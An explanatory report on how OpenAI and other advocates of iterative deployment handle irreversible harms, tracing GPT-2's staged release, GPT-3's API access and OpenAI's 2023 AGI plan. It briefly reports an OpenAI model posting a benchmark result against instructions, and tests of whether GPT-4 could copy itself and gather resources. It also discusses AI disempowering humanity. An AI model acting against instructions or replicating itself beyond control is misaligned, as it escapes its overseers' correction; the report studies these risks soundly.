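# How OpenAI and other advocates of iterative deployment address irreversible harms

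## What iterative deployment is and which harms it cannot undo

Iterative deployment is the policy of releasing increasingly capable AI systems and using experience with each one to make the next one safer. Its best-known advocate is OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and its 2023 plan for AGI defines AGI as AI systems generally smarter than humans. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the best way to make an AI system safe is to release it "iteratively and gradually". That December, in OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), he called the strategy one of the company's best decisions and the industry standard.

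Iterative deployment is meant to let developers learn from real use what they could not learn in the laboratory, and to give the public time to adapt while the stakes are, in the words of the 2023 plan, "relatively low". In a related practice, staged release, the developer gives a single model to larger and larger groups of users, or publishes it in increasingly large versions, and pauses to assess at each stage. A company can combine the two by releasing each new model in stages and applying what it learned to the next.

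Iterative deployment is a form of trial and error, which is how most engineering works. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend), describes the usual loop in which people try a design, see what goes wrong and try again until it works. He argues that the danger from AI therefore lies mainly where this loop fails. One way it can fail is through an error that nobody can undo. A harm is irreversible if no feasible measure can restore the loss, even after someone has found and stopped the cause. The questions for this report are whether OpenAI and other developers publicly admit that releasing AI step by step can cause such harms and, if it can, whether they defeat the argument for the policy.

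### The argument in four premises

Stated as an argument, iterative deployment rests on these premises:

1. Each step in capability is small, so a new system fails in ways that resemble the failures of the last one.
2. Early failures are bounded: they do damage, but within limits that a society can absorb.
3. Lessons carry over from one system to the next.
4. Developers can correct mistakes before the stakes rise.

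The premises depend on one another. If a new system differs only a little from its predecessor, the tests and safeguards engineers built for the predecessor will roughly fit it. After a large jump, they would be based on lessons about a different kind of machine. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from March 2025, describes the steady growth in models' usefulness as an advantage for safety, and insights from earlier models as useful but "not definitive" for later ones. Critics seldom deny that developers learn something from early systems. In the online discussion of *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, a 2026 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, several commenters concluded that the real dispute is over whether developers learn enough.

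*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how a developer might argue that a system is safe, defines a low-stakes context as one where it takes many bad actions to cause an unacceptable outcome. This definition gives "bounded" a more precise meaning. If a chatbot would have to give thousands of bad answers before the total damage became unacceptable, its developer can notice the pattern after a few dozen and retrain it. If a single action is enough to cause unacceptable damage, the developer has no pattern to notice beforehand. According to the paper, the low-stakes condition probably will not hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems.

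Irreversibility bears most directly on the premise about correction. Correcting a mistake can mean changing the system so that it stops making the mistake, or repairing the harm already done. The argument for iterative deployment needs only the first. If a chatbot permanently harms someone, the next version can't help that person, but it can still be safer, and in that narrow sense the method has worked. The premise fails outright when the irreversible event prevents anyone from correcting the system, because nobody can recall it, no time remains to study it, or switching it off would do more damage than leaving it on.

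The same difficulty appears in learning theory, the mathematical study of how machines learn. Nearly all of it assumes that a learner can recover from any error, as *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) points out. But a surgical robot, for example, should not try every possible behaviour to find the good ones. The paper instead describes an agent that sometimes asks a human mentor for help and performs nearly as well as the mentor, even when some errors are irreparable. The theorem covers software agents, not companies, but it suggests that where errors may be permanent, a learner must get some of its knowledge from somewhere other than its own mistakes. Similarly, the economist Joshua Gans holds that learning from market release is usable if people can "un-deploy" AI or fix its ills later, but runs into trouble if they cannot, according to Economic Policy's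 *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*.

A harm's size doesn't determine whether it can be undone, since even an enormous harm may be repairable given decades of work. Yudkowsky and others worry about a harm that is both permanent and total. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, uses "first critical try" to refer to the first point, if one comes, at which AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. A failure at that point would leave nobody to run the next iteration. Much smaller harms can also be irreversible. One person's death is permanent but sub-catastrophic, meaning that it falls below the scale that developers' risk frameworks call severe or catastrophic.

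### Rollback, repair and prevention

When a developer promises that it can "undo" a bad release, it may mean any of three things. Rollback means withdrawing a model or returning to an earlier version, which ends people's exposure. Repair means restoring the people the model has already harmed. Prevention means making sure the same failure does not happen again. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) lists the ability to pause or roll back among the things needed alongside testing before release. This is sensible, but pausing or rolling back a model does not repair the harm it has already done.

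International lawyers have long distinguished between stopping a wrongful act, preventing its repetition and repairing the damage. Under the rules on state responsibility in the United Nations' *Article 30. Cessation and non-repetition*, a state that breaks an obligation must stop the wrongful act if it is continuing, and must offer guarantees against repetition if circumstances require them. It has a separate duty to repair the damage. The commentary on the article quotes President Lyndon Johnson's complaint after repeated demonstrations against the American embassy in Moscow in 1964 and 1965: "Expressions of regret and compensation are no substitute for adequate protection." It also notes that stopping and repairing can look identical, as when a state frees hostages. The two are similarly easy to confuse in software, because restoring yesterday's copy of a file both removes the fault and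 repairs the damage.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for true restoration, which are hard to meet even for files. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full; the actor must be able to put it back without another person's intervention; and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. Waghmare and Sufi wrote the test for single actions by AI agents (programs that operate tools on a user's behalf), but it suits a product release just as well. If an action fails the test, the actor may still be able to compensate for it, but some difference from the earlier state will remain.

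Sources disagree about whether irreversible harm can be compensated. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) treats irreversible harm as graver because it removes the possibility of repair or compensation. But in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015) asks for compensation where reversal is impossible. Van de Poel's usage is more helpful, provided that nobody mistakes compensation for reversal. The United Nations guide *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012) separates the two by counting money towards remedying a harm only so far as it can return people to a situation equivalent to the one they had before.

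### Five cases

Whether a chatbot's wrong answer can be undone depends on what someone does with it. If a chatbot gives a user the wrong deadline for a tax return and the user checks the date that evening, a corrected answer fixes the mistake, and the developer can retrain the model to prevent a repeat. If the user misses the deadline and pays a fine, a refund still repairs the harm. A wrong answer about a drug dose looks much the same on the screen, but the person who relies on it may suffer lasting injury.

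Suppose that a user dies after a chatbot has encouraged them to harm themselves. Withdrawing the model protects other users, but nothing restores the person who died, and a payment to the family can ease only some of the family's own loss. Learning from the death can help prevent similar harm, but only to strangers. Developers need not wait for a death, however, because they may learn much of the same from a conversation that nearly ended badly. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) urges organisations that deploy AI to collect near misses through easy reporting channels and to turn them into new tests and controls.

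Releasing a model with open weights raises a different problem, because anyone can copy, run and alter its trained parameters. The developer can later delete the download page, but not the copies. It also can't prevent further misuse of that model by releasing a safer version, which reaches only the people who choose to install it. Publication is not itself an injury and may never lead to one, but it limits what anyone can do about injuries that follow. OpenAI met a mild form of this problem in 2026, when one of its models posted a result to a public benchmark against instructions. Staff quickly withdrew the result, but other participants had already seen it and used the method in their own entries.

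A successful release can also persuade a competitor to speed up, perhaps by cutting its testing from months to weeks. The 2023 plan lists "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible downsides of deployment. If the first company withdraws its model, the competitor still knows that such a product is possible and that people want it. The competitor could slow down again, so the change is not permanent in principle. But the first company cannot make it slow down, so by Waghmare and Sufi's test the company cannot reverse its action. Slowing down later would also not restore the months of testing the competitor skipped. Preventing another acceleration would take an agreement between companies or a law, not retraining a model.

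Dependence builds up more slowly. A benefits office might hand its casework to an AI system, lay off its experienced caseworkers, and discover three years later that the system wrongly rejects a certain kind of claim. The office could switch the system off in minutes, but thousands of people would then go without payments. If nobody recorded how the old office worked, it couldn't simply restore the old process. It could hire and train new staff, so the harm is expensive to reverse rather than strictly irreversible, and the expense grows with every year of use. The technology scholar David Collingridge described this pattern, which van de Poel calls the control dilemma: while a technology is easy to change, its social effects are uncertain, and by the time they are clear, society has often reorganized around it.

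Rollback can add to the damage in such a setting. In a small set of experiments on file recovery, Waghmare and Sufi let an agent edit a file, let a second writer make legitimate changes, and then restored the saved copy. This brought back the original text exactly but erased the second writer's work. Rolling back an AI system can likewise erase the work of an institution that has spent three years adapting to it.

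The death is the gravest of the hard-to-repair harms here. Permanent losses to people make learning by release harder to justify morally, but the company can still study what happened, change the model and protect the next user. Published weights, a faster race and a dependent institution may injure nobody at first, but each weakens a premise of the argument. Published weights and dependence leave developers less able to act on what they learn, while a race shortens the time for learning and may make the steps larger. When such changes to the conditions of release are permanent, they can make the learning useless.

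### Why a defender may accept some irreversible harm

The United Nations guide measures the severity of a harm by its scale (how grave it is), its scope (how many people it affects) and its irremediable character (how hard it is to remedy). These vary independently, so a harm can be beyond remedy but limited to one person, as when a worker loses a finger to a machine.

Defenders of iterative deployment can point out that societies accept harms of this kind from useful technologies. Cars and medicines kill people, and their makers improve them partly by studying the deaths. Some failures are also very hard to find in any other way. Suppose that a drug has a fatal side effect in one patient out of 10,000. A trial with 3,000 patients has roughly a 74 per cent chance of seeing no cases. If ten million people then take the drug, about 1,000 of them will die of the side effect unless someone notices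 it earlier. If the manufacturer begins with 100,000 patients and watches them closely, it should expect about ten deaths, which may be enough to reveal the problem. The example supports both learning from release and releasing in stages. It also shows that the harm done along the way is the rate of harm multiplied by the number of people exposed before somebody finds the cause and acts. A developer can later undo much of this harm if it is repairable, but deaths are permanent, so the total across many releases can be large even if each failure is limited.

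Medicine allows this trade-off only under certain conditions. Van de Poel starts from the ethics of experiments on human subjects and derives sixteen conditions for introducing a technology that society has little experience with. The people responsible should first exhaust other reasonable ways of learning about the risks, then monitor the results, scale up deliberately, avoid lock-in, and be able and willing to stop. He does not require that nobody be harmed, because nobody could guarantee that with an experimental technology. He also doubts that individual consent, the core safeguard of clinical trials, can work here, since anyone the technology might affect could veto it. He asks instead for approval by democratically legitimate bodies and a way to withdraw. Defenders of iterative deployment who cite medicines have to explain which of these protections a chatbot's users have, and what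 protects people who never chose to use it.

Cars are a more awkward precedent. Manufacturers learned from crashes, even fatal ones, and improved later models. But over the same decades, many cities arranged their housing, shops and jobs around driving, and residents who now want fewer cars find that layout far harder to change than a faulty brake or fuel tank.

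## 2019 to 2022: GPT-2 and release in stages

OpenAI first released a model in stages in 2019. It had trained the model, GPT-2, to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, and could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of fairly coherent prose. In its announcement of 14 February, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it could imagine people using the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and automate spam and phishing. It therefore published only a much smaller version, along with a technical paper and the code for generating text, and withheld the training data, the training code and the full model's weights.

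This broke with custom, because AI researchers routinely share their software openly, as Toby Shevlane observes in an Oxford dissertation that uses GPT-2 as a case study. Other laboratories had withheld models before, but Miles Brundage, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, thought it was new to cite misuse explicitly as the reason and to invite debate about the decision.

The announcement focused on misuse and did not mention that publication is permanent, but Brundage made that point in interviews. In 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, a podcast recorded on the day of the announcement, he noted that a trained system is easy to copy and that this affects how a developer should release it. The Lowdown Blog's *AI researchers debate ethics of sharing* (2019) reports that he called releasing the full models an "irreversible" move. According to VentureBeat's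 *AI Weekly*, he and his colleague Amanda Askell also said that OpenAI was not highly confident that good uses would outweigh bad ones.

Together, these remarks make a case for delay. OpenAI could publish the model later if withholding it proved too cautious, but it could do nothing about the copies if publishing proved a mistake. The case is weaker if someone else can train and publish the same model in the meantime, and OpenAI conceded from the start that some researchers could. It hoped only to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field more time to discuss the consequences.

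### Four sizes in nine months

In February 2019 OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, not to publish a larger version. It adopted the term "staged release" in May, when it released the second version. It released the last version on 5 November, as Synced (2019) reported.

| 2019 | Version published | Who had access to larger versions |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | OpenAI, which had let a few journalists try the full model |
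| May | 355 million | Partners in AI and security research |
| August | 774 million | Four research institutions studying the full model |
| November | 1.5 billion | No larger version remained |

(OpenAI's first posts gave the two smallest versions as 117 and 345 million parameters.)

OpenAI paused between releases to assess the risks. Before the May release, it considered how easily people could get coherent text from each size of the model, how soon others were likely to replicate the model, what uses OpenAI had observed, and what experts inferred about uses it could not observe. By August, it also had formal partners. Cornell University was studying how readily people believe machine-written disinformation, and a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute was studying what extremists could do with the model. The University of Oregon was studying bias in the model, and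 the University of Texas was studying how to detect its output. OpenAI said it planned to release the full model within a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version might change that plan.

OpenAI could not reverse any of these releases, even the smallest, but staging let it stop before releasing the next size. If the 355-million-parameter version had caused serious trouble, that version would have remained in circulation, but OpenAI could have withheld the better ones. This is a real protection, but it works only if trouble shows up at the smaller size. If a model writes too clumsily for propagandists to bother with, the absence of misuse is weak evidence about a successor that writes well enough to be worth using.

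### What OpenAI found

Readers found GPT-2 convincing. In an experiment by the Cornell researchers, 72 per cent of one group judged its articles credible, against 83 per cent for real articles from the *New York Times*, although a person had picked out some of its better samples, as a propagandist would. OpenAI said in August that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models. In a later Cornell survey, the average credibility score was 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*. The small difference between the last two scores made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model.

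That reasoning is sound, but it depends on what was already public. The full model scored only 0.19 points above a version that nobody could withdraw anymore, but it scored 0.84 points above the May release. When each stage is permanent, it becomes the baseline for judging the next, so steps that each look small can add up to a large change.

The Middlebury researchers retrained GPT-2 on writing from four ideological positions (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism) and showed that the resulting models could produce synthetic propaganda for each. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text, which fell short of the 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accuracy that OpenAI had estimated in August a working system would probably need. The difference matters because most text is not machine-generated. If a detector wrongly flagged 5 per cent of human writing,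 it would flag 50,000 posts a day on a website with a million human-written daily posts; at an error rate of 0.01 per cent, it would flag 100. OpenAI published the detector anyway to help other researchers, while admitting that this would also help adversaries evade it.

By November, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence" of misuse. It had found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, documentation or actual instances. It acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats. This evidence is limited because people who download a model run it on their own machines, where the developer cannot monitor them.

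Most of this knowledge came from experiments that OpenAI and its partners ran on credibility, retraining and detection, rather than from the public releases. They could test the full model because they had private access to it. The public releases showed that nobody had visibly misused the smaller versions, and they gave some evidence of benefits. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) mentions code completion, grammar help and work on medical question-answering. GPT-2 is therefore better evidence for testing a model with selected outsiders before an irreversible step than for learning from the step itself.

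By November, withholding GPT-2 offered less protection because other organisations had released larger language models since August. This gave OpenAI another reason to finish the release. OpenAI said it had kept to its original plan so that the field would have a complete test case.

### The objections of the time

Many researchers thought that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. In The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), Hugh Zhang, an editor of the magazine, argued that none of the published samples was good enough for a malicious person to use directly. In the announcement's main example, a story about English-speaking unicorns, the animals had one horn in the first sentence and four in the second. Zhang also distinguished destructive technologies, such as the atom bomb, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. He argued that society has to restrict access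 to nuclear weapons because knowing about them protects nobody from fallout. For deceptive technologies, he thought publicity was the better defence, because people who know that photographs can be faked are harder to fool. He would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed to a release date.

Zhang's distinction affects how much the permanence of publication should matter. If the public adapts to fake text as it did to fake photographs, a release can be irreversible while most of its harm fades. The argument is less reassuring about people deceived before the public adapts, and it does not cover spam or harassment, which can cause harm even when the recipient knows a machine wrote them.

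Brundage said he understood why some saw the announcement as exaggerated, and that OpenAI should have distinguished more precisely between GPT-2 and the broader class of systems it was worried about. Others called the announcement a publicity stunt. OpenAI had courted the press. Jack Clark, its policy director, said on the podcast that the announcement was like a manufacturer leading its press campaign with the news that its lawnmower leaks a little oil. He said the aim was to get journalists to discuss a side of AI that OpenAI thought they were neglecting. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, complained that journalists had tried the full model before independent researchers could, that headlines about a robot apocalypse had followed, and that OpenAI had published a list of risks without rigorously assessing them.

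EFF also criticised OpenAI's description of its decision as "an experiment in responsible disclosure". In computer security, a researcher who finds a flaw keeps it quiet until the software's maker has fixed it. EFF pointed out that fake text has no maker who can issue a fix, so secrecy only keeps the public from preparing. This objection is central to staged release, because a delay before an irreversible act is useful only if something improves in the meantime. During GPT-2's staged release, people did learn more about the risks, but detection still fell short. Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate who had recreated GPT-2 and published the result, thought that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because such models were the best tools for recognising their own output. OpenAI moved partway towards this view in November, when it gave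 help with detection as a reason for publishing the full model.

Some observers were less critical. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, of which OpenAI was a member, called the staged release a useful experiment. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, saw little use in it for a model so easy to replicate but thought it might set a precedent. Hugging Face, which develops language software, and the Allen Institute for AI had by then adopted similar approaches. In August OpenAI said that nobody had yet publicly released a model of GPT-2's full size, although more than five groups had told it they had replicated GPT-2.

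Clark (2024), by then at Anthropic, returned to the episode five years later in his newsletter, *Import AI 375*. He wrote that every misuse on the 2019 list had happened, but mostly with far better systems and much later than he had expected, and with less effect so far. He thought the most disruptive use was probably one not on the list, the mass production of low-grade content for money. He thought he and his colleagues had gone wrong by imagining what an evil OpenAI would do with the model. Few groups have that kind of skill, and misuse spread only when simple interfaces let anyone use the technology.

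He also suspected that the slow release had backfired by provoking people to replicate GPT-2 to prove OpenAI wrong. The delay could not have lasted in any case, since by his rough estimate training such a model cost at most $100,000 in 2019 and at most $500 in 2024. He concluded more generally that people in his position have a poor record of predicting the timing, scale and severity of harms.

Clark took this as a reason for humility about restrictive policies, and it counts against withholding a model because of a list of imagined misuses. But a developer who cannot predict severity also cannot be sure of recognising the one release that it ought not to make. GPT-2 did not test whether a developer could recognise such a release, because the harms it was supposed to cause turned out to need a better model. OpenAI and Brundage, who had left the company by then, disagreed in 2025 about what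 the episode had shown.

### Keeping the model on the server

In June 2020, OpenAI began offering its next model, GPT-3, through an application programming interface (API) instead of publishing the weights. Customers send text to a model on OpenAI's servers and receive its reply. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for this choice: selling access would pay for its research, the models were too large for most people to run, and an API made it easier to respond to misuse. OpenAI felt it was safer to widen access gradually than to publish a model whose "access cannot be adjusted if it turns out to have harmful applications". Malicious use of GPT-2, by contrast, would be difficult to prevent once the model was open.

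OpenAI began with a private test for a limited group. Developers had to pass a review before launching an application, and explain who would use it, how open-ended it was and what they would do about misuse. OpenAI could end a customer's access for harassment, spam, deception and similar abuses. During GPT-2's staged release, OpenAI could only decide whether to go ahead with the next release, but now it could also reverse the current one. It did not publish the weights of another language model until 2025.

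In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) places these methods on a six-level scale: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, API access, downloadable and fully open. A provider of hosted models can track use, limit how much each customer generates and revoke access. Once people can download a model, its developer has trouble tracking misuse, and users can more easily remove its safety controls. But hosting limits what outside researchers can examine and concentrates power in the companies that own the servers, so EFF's complaint about GPT-2 applies at least as strongly to GPT-3.

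A developer can reverse a hosted release only while the model's weights stay secret. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later. Somebody leaked them after 12 days, and the company could no longer release the model in stages or withdraw it.

Keeping a model on a secure server lets a developer roll back access to it but not undo harm already done. Closing a fraudster's account, for example, does not return a victim's money. *Best practices for deploying language models*, a set of principles that OpenAI published with other developers, acknowledges that prevention cannot completely eliminate unintended harm in some cases. It therefore asks developers to document known weaknesses.

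### What two years of hosted access taught

In March 2022, OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* reported that deployment had taught the company far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have. The company said it had detected and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3, often for purposes it had not anticipated or had not expected to be so common. Its rules and detection systems had at first targeted misleading political content and malicious software, but the misuse it found included spam promoting dubious medical products and people using the model to act out racist fantasies. Neither had featured as prominently in its early risk assessments as organised propaganda.

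OpenAI capped the length of GPT-3's output because past propaganda campaigns had relied on people writing long misleading articles. When it tried longer outputs with a small number of customers, it found that the caps had made little difference to policy violations. It came to think short posts that amplify misleading content might be the greater risk. OpenAI also admitted that it had been slow to deal with some misuse where it lacked a clear policy. It said it had filtered toxic material out of GPT-3's training data less aggressively than it might have, because it had at first regarded the model as an internal research project.

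This is much better evidence for iterative deployment than GPT-2 provides. OpenAI was wrong about how people would misuse its model and built a safeguard on that assumption, then corrected itself after watching what customers did. It could do so for two reasons. The model ran on OpenAI's own servers, where the company could see the misuse and change the rules, and spam and abusive roleplay are mostly low-stakes misuse that a developer can catch as a pattern. OpenAI noted that its lessons were most relevant to others who deploy through an API.

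In its 2022 account, OpenAI described harms by type and by how common they were, but did not sort them by whether they could be repaired. It counted the actors it had stopped but not the people those actors had reached. Somebody who gave up an effective treatment for a product advertised in spam written with GPT-3 could have been permanently injured, and OpenAI would not have learned of it by closing the spammer's account. OpenAI had also built software to detect prohibited content, including text about self-harm, but it reported no related case of harm to a user. Its customers were then mostly developers and researchers, and ChatGPT would not be released for another eight months.

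## 2023: OpenAI's plan for AGI and its critics

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. On 24 February 2023 it published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay by Sam Altman on why the company would keep releasing stronger systems on the way to AGI. Altman had sent drafts to outsiders, including Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thought OpenAI was on track to get everyone killed.

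### "One shot to get it right"

Altman wrote that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far, which made "planning in a vacuum" very difficult. In a footnote, he gave two examples from OpenAI's history. Its founders had not expected that making models larger would matter so much, and they had been wrong to think that the company should release everything. He concluded that OpenAI had to learn by deploying weaker versions of the technology to "minimize 'one shot to get it right' scenarios".

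Altman did not define the phrase, but it suggests a situation where the first attempt with a very powerful system must succeed because nobody could recover from a failure. The phrase is the closest he came to discussing irreversible harm in the essay, which does not use the word "irreversible".

Weaker systems might help with such scenarios in two ways. If each system is only slightly more capable than the last, most failures should happen while people can still recover from them. And if a decisive attempt does come, a developer who has run similar systems may be more likely to get it right. Altman's approach could therefore make irreversible failure less likely, but it offered no way to deal with such a failure if it happened. If practice cut the chance of failure on the decisive attempt from 50 per cent to 10 per cent, the gain would be enormous, but a failure would still be permanent.

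He also argued that a gradual transition lets people "collectively" work out what they want "while the stakes are relatively low". The stakes of a 2023 chatbot were low for society compared with those of AGI, but an individual user's life could still be at risk. The argument assumes that people will decide what they want before the stakes rise, and that they will still be free to act on those decisions.

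A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave a reason to doubt this. It warned that as people come to rely on AI for learning and research, AI systems could reinforce whole ideologies and "lock them in", "foreclosing future contestation, reflection, and improvement". OpenAI expected this to happen unless people worked out in advance how to govern the systems and share their benefits. A society could then lose some of its ability to change its mind during the period that Altman wanted it to use for making decisions.

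### A short timeline and a slow takeoff

Altman thought a gradual transition to AGI was better than a sudden one. In another footnote, he explained what he meant by gradual, distinguishing how soon the first AGI arrives (the timeline) from how quickly much more powerful systems follow it (the takeoff). He wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was a short timeline and a slow takeoff.

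A slow takeoff gives people longer to study powerful systems and adapt to them. Altman was worried about AGI but still wanted it soon, because he thought that a short timeline would make it easier for developers to coordinate and would leave less of a "compute overhang", a stock of computing power that somebody could suddenly put to use. If the price of computing halved every two years and all developers stopped work for ten, the same budget would then buy 32 times as much computing, and the first project to resume could leap past every system that anyone had studied. Steady progress uses computing power as it becomes available, which leaves less for such a leap.

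This is hard to reconcile with other things OpenAI wrote. Altman expected AI that speeds up AI research to bring change "pretty quickly in the final stages", even if the transition started slowly. In that case the steps would grow larger just as mistakes became harder to undo. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* also lists "accelerated AI timelines" among the dangers of a race, although OpenAI had described short timelines as an advantage in its earlier footnote. The two views are compatible if an earlier AGI is safer except when it comes early because rivals have cut their testing. OpenAI did not explain how it would get an early AGI without encouraging that kind of race.

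The overhang argument also seems to be a reason not to build more chips. In February 2024, when Altman was seeking money for a huge expansion of chip manufacturing, the journalist Garrison Lovely argued in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* that, by Altman's own reasoning, a larger supply would make the transition more dangerous. A participant in an online discussion of the essay replied that chips create an overhang only if they sit idle, and that progress stays continuous if developers use each new chip at once and learn from the results. This is a fair point about sudden jumps, but it abandons the idea that a limited supply of chips would slow the takeoff. Another participant said that most people who expect AGI to grow out of existing methods hold that idea, and guessed that Altman once did too. Lovely later added that in 2025 OpenAI had secured up to $1.5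 trillion in computing deals.

### The harms Altman named

OpenAI was unusually frank about how badly AGI could go, but Altman did not say which harms could be undone, though his proposed responses give some indication.

| Harm | Response in the essay | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse, including help to malicious actors | Wide but agreed limits on use; standards for withdrawing a model | Not stated; withdrawal would not repair injuries |
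| Drastic accidents | Growing caution; better alignment methods and tests | Not stated |
| Social and economic disruption | Time to adapt the economy and pass regulation | Treated as something society can adjust to; nothing on losses that individuals cannot recover |
| An unsafe race | Agreements to slow down; helping a rival instead of racing it | Treated as something developers can still slow or stop |
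| Misaligned superintelligence | Alignment research; a slow takeoff | Treated as irreversible by implication, as an existential risk |
| An autocracy with a decisive lead in superintelligence | None specific | Not stated, though "decisive" suggests that it would be very hard to reverse |

Altman wrote that OpenAI would "operate as if these risks are existential". Researchers usually define an existential risk as one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, so he was acknowledging a risk of irreversible harm on the largest scale.

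He did not mention irreversible harm on a small scale, such as the death of one user, though OpenAI had some reason to think about it. Before GPT-4's release, testers had got an early version to produce advice or encouragement for self-harm, and OpenAI trained the model to refuse such requests. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* classes this output as "harmful content", alongside hate speech and erotica. That category describes what a model writes and does not separate text that offends a reader from text that might contribute to a death.

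### When the plan would change

Altman wrote that the balance between the benefits and downsides of deployment could at some point "shift, in which case we would significantly change our plans around continuous deployment". His examples of downsides were empowering malicious actors, creating social and economic disruption, and accelerating an unsafe race. This passage matters to anyone worried about irreversible harm because Altman concedes in it that the harms of releasing models might come to outweigh the value of what is learned from releasing them.

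Altman's essay leaves the decision to "we". He noted that a nonprofit governed OpenAI and could override its commercial interests, and that a cap on shareholders' returns reduced the temptation to deploy something catastrophic. He did not say who would review the balance or how often, though a reader might infer that the nonprofit's board had the last word. These safeguards were also tied to a particular corporate structure, and an archived copy of the essay in Longterm Wiki's *Planning for AGI and Beyond* includes a notice, added in October 2025, that its information about that structure is out of date. By then, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* had set out a procedure for frontier models in which an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them.

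Altman did not say what threshold or evidence would lead OpenAI to change its plan, or what the new plan would involve. If OpenAI stopped releasing models but kept training them, its next release would be a bigger jump, and the "one shot" scenario would become more likely. To avoid this, OpenAI would have to slow its training too, which Altman did not mention in his reservation.

Weighing benefits against downsides as they appear works best when the downsides start small and can be repaired, which may not be true of a race between companies. Once a rival has hired staff and ordered chips, evidence that the race has accelerated comes too late to prevent the acceleration, so a developer has to rely on predictions.

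Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI asked forecasters with good track records how different ways of launching the model would affect the race to develop AI. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, they predicted that waiting another six months or publicising the launch less would reduce acceleration. OpenAI had already spent six months on safety work, partly to limit this acceleration, and it released the model in March 2023. It described the launch as a balance between minimising risk, enabling good uses and learning from deployment.

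The forecasters had found evidence of a downside that Altman had named a few weeks earlier, but OpenAI did not change its plan. This does not prove that OpenAI chose wrongly, since it called its forecasting experimental and did not report how large the effect of a delay would be. But OpenAI had not stated a threshold for changing the plan, so outsiders could not tell whether it should have. They still could not tell in 2026, when developers began holding back models and people asked whether the balance between the upsides and downsides of deployment had shifted.

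Altman also wrote that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the leading developers to limit how fast they increased their computing power. On 22 March 2023, less than four weeks later, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) quoted this sentence and answered: "That point is now." The open letter asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Altman objected that it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed.

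A compute overhang would have been a weak objection to this proposal. If prices halve every two years, a six-month pause lets the same budget buy only about 19 per cent more computing, though companies could add to this by stockpiling chips. MIT Technology Review's *Six months on from the pause letter* (2023) noted that September that the pause had never happened. The letter's signatories believed that the moment had come, OpenAI disagreed, and nothing in the essay could settle the question.

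### What a laboratory cannot teach

OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (5 April 2023) makes the practical case for gradual release. The company tests each system before release and asks outside experts for feedback, but "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", and it cannot predict all the ways people will use or abuse its technology. It therefore releases new systems gradually, with safeguards, to a widening group of people, and monitors their use through its own services. OpenAI adds that it might sometimes need longer than the six months it spent on GPT-4, and that governments and companies will have to ensure that nobody cuts corners to get ahead.

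OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 supports the claim about laboratories, since the company failed to foresee much of the misuse it later found. But the same ignorance makes release riskier, because a company that cannot predict how people will abuse a model also cannot predict which abuses will do permanent damage. The limits of testing show that release can teach a company something new, but not whether the harm done in the process can be repaired.

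OpenAI's evidence of improvement has a similar gap. The company reported that GPT-4 was 82 per cent less likely than its predecessor to respond to requests for prohibited content, so it would respond to 18 such requests for every 100 the older model responded to. This is a large improvement for any one user, but if people send six times as many of these requests, GPT-4 would respond to more of them in total than the older model did. The total matters as well as the rate when the harm is permanent.

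Developers need to assess some dangers before release because the first real case might be irreversible. If a model could copy itself onto other people's computers, for example, shutting down OpenAI's servers would not remove the copies. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 could use a little money and a cloud computing account to earn more, set up copies of itself and make itself more robust. Early versions were ineffective. But the testers had not examined the final version or given the model extra training for the task, and OpenAI acknowledged in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* that they would have to do both before reaching a reliable judgement.

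### Soares's comments on the draft

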